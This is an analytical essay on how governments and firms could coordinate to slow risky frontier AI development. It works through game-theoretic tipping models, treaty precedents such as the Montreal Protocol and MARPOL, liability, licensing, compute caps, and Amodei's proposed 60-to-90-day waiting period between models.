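A firm whose nine rivals all adopt gains 5 by adopting, so a charge of more than 5 on every adopter ends general adoption. All ten firms then hold back, and none of them pays the charge. A smaller charge does not move the group to restraint by itself, but it reduces the number of firms that must hold back together before the rest follow.

| Charge on adoption | Adopting rivals at the tipping point | Firms that must switch together |
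|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 4 | 8 | 2 |
| More than 5 | No tipping point | None |

A government could instead pay firms to switch to restraint one at a time. The first firm to switch has nine adopting rivals and needs 5 to make up for its loss. The second has eight and needs 4, and the next three need 3, 2 and 1. The sixth has only four adopting rivals, so it does equally well either way and a token payment is enough. The last four switch without payment. The payments total 15, while the ten firms together gain 85.

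That price applies if the firms switch in quick succession. If the payoffs are yearly and only one firm switches each year, those that have already switched need compensation until enough others join them, and the price rises to 35.

A credible guarantee could be cheaper. Suppose a government promises to cover any loss a firm takes by holding back while too many rivals adopt, plus a little extra. Each firm then does better by holding back, whatever it expects the others to do, so all of them hold back and the government pays nothing. If five firms adopted anyway, the government would owe each of the other five slightly more than 1.

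A firm loses nothing by signing a binding pledge that takes effect only once seven firms have signed, because if too few sign, the signatories carry on as before. If six have signed, the seventh firm raises its payoff from 1.5 to 5.5 by signing, and its payoff rises to 10 as the remaining three join. Once seven have signed, no signatory would gain by leaving. A threshold of five would leave members tempted to quit, and a threshold of ten would give every firm a veto.

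The pledge can still fail if every firm expects only three or four signatures, because then no firm has a reason to sign. But a firm loses nothing by signing a pledge that fails, whereas it loses 5 by holding back alone. In practice, signing may carry a risk under antitrust law.

### Whom to persuade first

Real firms differ in size and influence, so it matters which of them move first. In *Interdependent Security*, Heal and Kunreuther (2004) looked for the cheapest critical coalition, meaning the group that costs least to persuade among those that can tip the rest. Their main example is airline security. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in December 1988 began its journey in Malta, on an airline with minimal security, and nobody inspected the bag in Frankfurt or London. An airline that screens its own bags can still lose a plane to a careless partner. Since a plane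 can be lost only once, screening is worth more to an airline when its partners screen too.

In their numerical example, three airlines each stand to lose 1,000 from a bomb. A bag loaded by airline 3 is three times as likely to blow up another airline's plane as one loaded by airline 1 or 2.

| | Airlines 1 and 2, each | Airline 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of screening | 85 | 200 |
| Value of screening if no other airline does it | 63 | 162 |
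| Expected loss if nobody screens | 433 | 352 |

At first no airline screens, because screening costs each one more than it is worth. A subsidy of 38 makes it worthwhile for airline 3. Once airline 3 screens, screening is worth 90 to each of airlines 1 and 2, which is more than it costs them, so they screen without a subsidy. Subsidising airlines 1 and 2 instead would cost 44 and leave airline 3 indifferent between screening and not screening. Airlines 1 and 2 each end up 348 better off, so they could easily pay airline 3's subsidy themselves.

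To find the smallest critical coalition, Heal and Kunreuther rank the players by how much harm each does to the others, then add players from the top until everyone else wants to follow. This works if each player affects all the others equally and the ranking stays the same as players switch. If the ranking changes, they rank the remaining players again after each choice, as they do in *Supermodularity and Tipping* (2006). If players also affect some rivals more than others, the only general method may be to try every order.

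Heal and Kunreuther assume that each member of the coalition demands payment as if it were switching alone. In the ten-firm example, five members would each demand 5, for a total of 25. The total falls by 10 if each firm can see that others have already moved.

They also say that the cheapest critical coalition is always the smallest, but their proof shows only that it has no unnecessary members. Suppose firm A's restraint adds 6 to every other firm's gain from holding back, B's and C's add 3 each, and D's adds 1. A and D would each need a payment of 5 to hold back alone, and B and C would each need 1. Paying A 5 would tip the other three, but paying B and C 1 each would tip A and D for a total of 2. Two mid-sized AI companies that are almost willing to hold back might therefore be a better place to start than a reluctant market leader.

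Some precautions cannot tip a group. A fully effective vaccine protects whoever takes it, so each vaccinated person makes vaccination less necessary for the next. Similarly, when research is shared, a firm has less reason to do its own because it can wait for its rivals' results. A pledge to fund and publish safety research may therefore need permanent support, even where a pledge to hold back would spread by itself.

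### When the same remedies fail

The low prices above depend on the group being in an assurance game. The next table compares that game with two harder cases. In the prisoner's dilemma, each adopter earns 5 more than in the assurance game, so a firm gains by adopting even when nobody else has. In the hold-out case, the first adopter creates all the danger and one firm will never stop.

| | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma | Determined hold-out |
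|---|---|---|---|
| Charge that makes willing firms switch | More than 5 | More than 10 | More than 2 |
| Charge that keeps them from going back | None | More than 1 | More than 2 |
| Payments for switching in quick succession | 15 once | 55, then 10 a year | 18 a year |
| A member's payoff when seven hold back | 5.5, up from 1.5 | 5.5, down from 6.5 | 2.5, up from 1.5 |
| Its payoff if it left the seven | 4.5 | 9.5 | 4.5 |

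In the prisoner's dilemma, a group of eight firms would gain by holding back, and each would get 7. But any member could get 10 by leaving, and the two firms outside the group would already get 10.5, so every firm would want to be outside. Reassurance does not remove that temptation, and charges and payments can remove it only for as long as they continue.

If one firm is determined to hold out against restraint, a government could pay the other nine firms 18 a year and leave the danger unchanged. Only a measure that targets the hold-out, such as a ban, a buyout or the loss of its chips, removes the danger.

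### Ozone, oil tankers and hockey helmets

Governments have used participation thresholds before. In September 1987 they adopted the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It was to take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven parties, accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of those chemicals in 1986, had ratified it. The consumption requirement meant that eleven small users could not bring it into force by themselves. The protocol took effect on time, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

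The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, so each new member left the outsiders with fewer trading partners. The economist Scott Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), gives these restrictions much of the credit for the treaty's success. Wagner, whom Heal and Kunreuther cite, studied ratification dates and concluded that each country's ratification made others more likely to ratify. Joining therefore became more attractive as others joined, but this tipping effect was not the only reason countries took part. Some rich countries stood to gain from cutting their own use even if others did not, and China and India joined only after the members had agreed in 1990 to pay poorer countries' extra costs.

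Barrett describes a similar case with oil tankers. A 1954 convention limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, where hardly anyone could check. Its successor, MARPOL, required large new tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, which a port inspector can see. To take effect, MARPOL needed 15 states with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage, and it did so in October 1983. States with nearly all the world's tonnage have since joined. A tanker without the tanks was worth less as more ports could turn it away, so this agreement also became more attractive as more states joined.

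An AI agreement could copy both treaties by denying non-members chips, cloud computing or customers, and by choosing a rule that inspectors can easily check. A state or company that expected AI to give it a decisive lead would feel less pressure to join, because it might not need foreign customers.

In 1979 the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory for players who signed contracts from June of that year, and let the others play without one if they signed a waiver. Most players already wore helmets by then, and the last one without a helmet, Craig MacTavish, retired in 1997. Helmets probably became more acceptable as more players wore them, but the rule would have worked even if playing without one gave an advantage, because newcomers had no choice. It succeeded because one league controlled who could play and could wait 18 years for the exempt players to retire. An AI rule with the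 same exemption would bind new companies but not the developers of the most advanced systems.

### Liability and licences

Liability acts as a charge that an adopter pays only if harm occurs. Suppose a firm in the ten-firm example has a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster. For its expected charge to be 5, a court would have to be able to collect 250. If the firm is worth only 50, the expected charge is 1. With that charge, five firms rather than six are enough to tip the group toward restraint, but general adoption remains stable.

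Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a way to estimate how much a perfect liability system could do. Three developers compete through a dangerous period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to use for making AI more capable. In the main scenario, which is an illustration rather than a forecast, the period lasts 18 months if the developers race, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that served their joint interests would lengthen the period to 69 months and reduce the chance to 4.1%.

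In Gan's model, developers race because each wants to win and ignores most of the harm its speed could do to the others. The published figures imply that making each developer count that harm in full would close more than 60% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the same change would close about 81% of it. Real liability would do less because no court can collect damages on that scale.

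*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed liability can deter unsafe deployment even when the worst outcome is extinction, because survivable and fatal failures are both caused by misaligned AI and a developer cannot tell in advance which will occur. The threat of lawsuits over survivable failures therefore makes developers more careful about both. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition already leads AI companies to prevent many ordinary accidents, since safer products sell better, while they neglect research on catastrophic risks. If ordinary accidents and catastrophes have different causes, liability may mostly encourage precautions that companies would have taken anyway.

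In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei says he wants to keep existing liability alongside new regulation. A company would be responsible for harm if it failed to take reasonable care, even if it had complied with AI law. This standard could weaken as adoption spreads, because courts often treat common practice in an industry as evidence of reasonable care. The expected cost of liability would then be lowest when every company had adopted the risky capability, which is when a high cost is most needed. But courts can reject common practice as a defence. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not having working radios, although most tug owners did not supply them.

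Licensing avoids the problem of collecting damages because it stops a company before any harm occurs. It works in a prisoner's dilemma as well as in an assurance game, since a company refused a license cannot adopt, however much it would gain. It also assures each company that its domestic rivals face the same rule. Its weakness is that the regulator has to judge which systems are too dangerous. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, supports giving governments this power but expects that disputes over its use will be unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is immature (Lifland, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). A regulator could also favor established companies and keep out careful newcomers.

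Being careful may also help companies recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice after a few candidates mentioned it. Such pressure could spread practices that companies find less burdensome than losing good staff, but a long slowdown might drive away researchers who want to work on the most capable systems. Mowshowitz adds that recruits may praise a practice to show that they fit in, which would mislead the other companies about its importance. He also objects that Anthropic's effort to lead by example encourages rivals to race on capabilities.

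### Limits on computing power and checks on training

A government can slow development by limiting the computing power that companies use to improve AI. Lifland prefers such a cap to blocking individual models that look too dangerous. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure a model's danger, but they would also need to know what the chips were being used for, because the same chips can train new models or serve customers.

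A modest limit on capability research gives little extra time, because companies keep adding chips. In Gan's model, halving the share of computing power spent on this research, from 50% to 25%, lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to only 22. By the same formula, extending it to 69 months would require a share of about 0.06%. A shared rule that strict would stop almost all capability research at first and let it grow only as the total supply of chips grew.

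A slowdown reduces risk only if safety researchers use the extra time well. If the danger comes mainly from models already in use and researchers learn little about controlling them, slower progress prolongs exposure to that danger. Limits on computing power can also take resources away from safety work, especially when only a few companies compete. Wioletta Dziuda, who co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, told the University of Chicago that governments could reduce the number of competitors and give each more support, so that companies have the resources to work on both safety and capability.

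Checks on training make a limit easier to trust, but they do not set one. On 29 September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. According to Gan, it sets no penalties and does not address the speed of development. In Gan's model, such an accord does not slow the race, because each developer gains as much from speed as before. It can lead developers to do more safety work, but the effect is limited. If all of them spent 25% of their computing power on safety, rather than the 5% in the main scenario, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 53.6%.

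Checks could do more if they supported a pledge, because each signatory could confirm that the others were complying. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that checks slow the race during development but make its last stage unstable. A company has little reason to cheat if it expects rivals to detect the cheating early, but one about to gain a decisive lead might finish before they could respond. Checks that also reveal how capable each system is can calm rivals who learn they are far apart and alarm those who learn they are close. *Information Hazards in AI Races* finds that such openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when a lead is very likely to decide the race.

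### Changing who competes

Reducing the number of firms helps only if it also reduces the pressure they put on one another. If six of the ten firms closed and nothing else changed, each of the remaining four would have at most three adopting rivals, and general adoption would no longer be stable. If the ten instead merged into five, each doing twice as much harm to its rivals, the gain from adopting would be 2*k* − 4. This equals 4 when all five have adopted, so general adoption would still be stable.

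Gan finds that each developer races harder when there are more developers, as long as the total danger at a given pace does not depend on their number. Other models give different results for the effect of the number of developers alone, and mergers have drawbacks that these models leave out, such as higher prices and more concentrated power. A government that relied on a few companies would also find it harder to shut down one that behaved recklessly.

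A public developer could compete with private firms while putting safety before speed. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that this can improve welfare in some environments, partly because private competitors respond by becoming more careful. But a public project too far behind to affect its rivals' chances would have little influence on them. In the ten-firm example, it would also not reduce the number of adopters unless it replaced one of them. A project close to the front could compete for scarce chips and researchers, and a later government could order it to race.

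Removing the advantage of being ahead can also weaken the contest. If all the developers in Gan's model published their capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace set by the common rule. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late and leave out some research, and foreign rivals can also read them. A company that published everything while its rivals kept their work secret would help them catch up.

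### Amodei's November plan

On 30 November 2026 Amodei asked Congress for a law that combined several of these measures. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or use it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and evaluators embedded in the company would check its safety practices. The government could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.

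Amodei also proposed a speed limit on the use of AI to build better AI. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. The aim is to prevent a cycle in which each model builds its successor without human understanding.

Two groups estimated the delay from such a wait, but both used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland's figures are medians of wide ranges. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimated the delay to superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

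| Wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 days, or 60 to 90 for Lifland | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later |

The delay is short because companies can continue their research with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If each day of waiting produced 2.1 days of delay, as in Gould and Bostock's 60-day case, an extra year would require waiting about 174 days after every model.

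The 90-day wait could also reduce the reward for being first. According to Amodei, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company with a three-month lead had to wait 90 days, a rival would have time to train a similar model before the company could use its new one to extend that lead. But companies could weaken the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted as significant. They could also use a new model in secret, so the speed limit depends on evaluators detecting such use.

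Anthropic has taken some of these steps without requiring any rival to do the same. It postponed the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment, though no incident had forced it to (Constantin, *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). It also adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Both steps sacrifice more than its September offer to admit evaluators. Lifland estimates that the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, since other research continues, but welcomes the 14-day wait partly as practice. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares Anthropic's offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

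Gan finds that when one developer slows to the common pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit. A conditional pledge could add to Anthropic's first step. For example, a company could wait 14 days whatever its rivals did, and 60 days once developers with most of the industry's computing power had agreed to do the same. A legal limit would be more reliable because it would also bind domestic companies that refused to sign. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day, so the companies that such a law would restrict most may not be the main obstacle to it.

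An American law would not bind developers in China. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. A wait of 60 to 90 days would use up less of the American lead than a pause, but it would offer little protection if a single system built in a country without the rule could endanger everyone.
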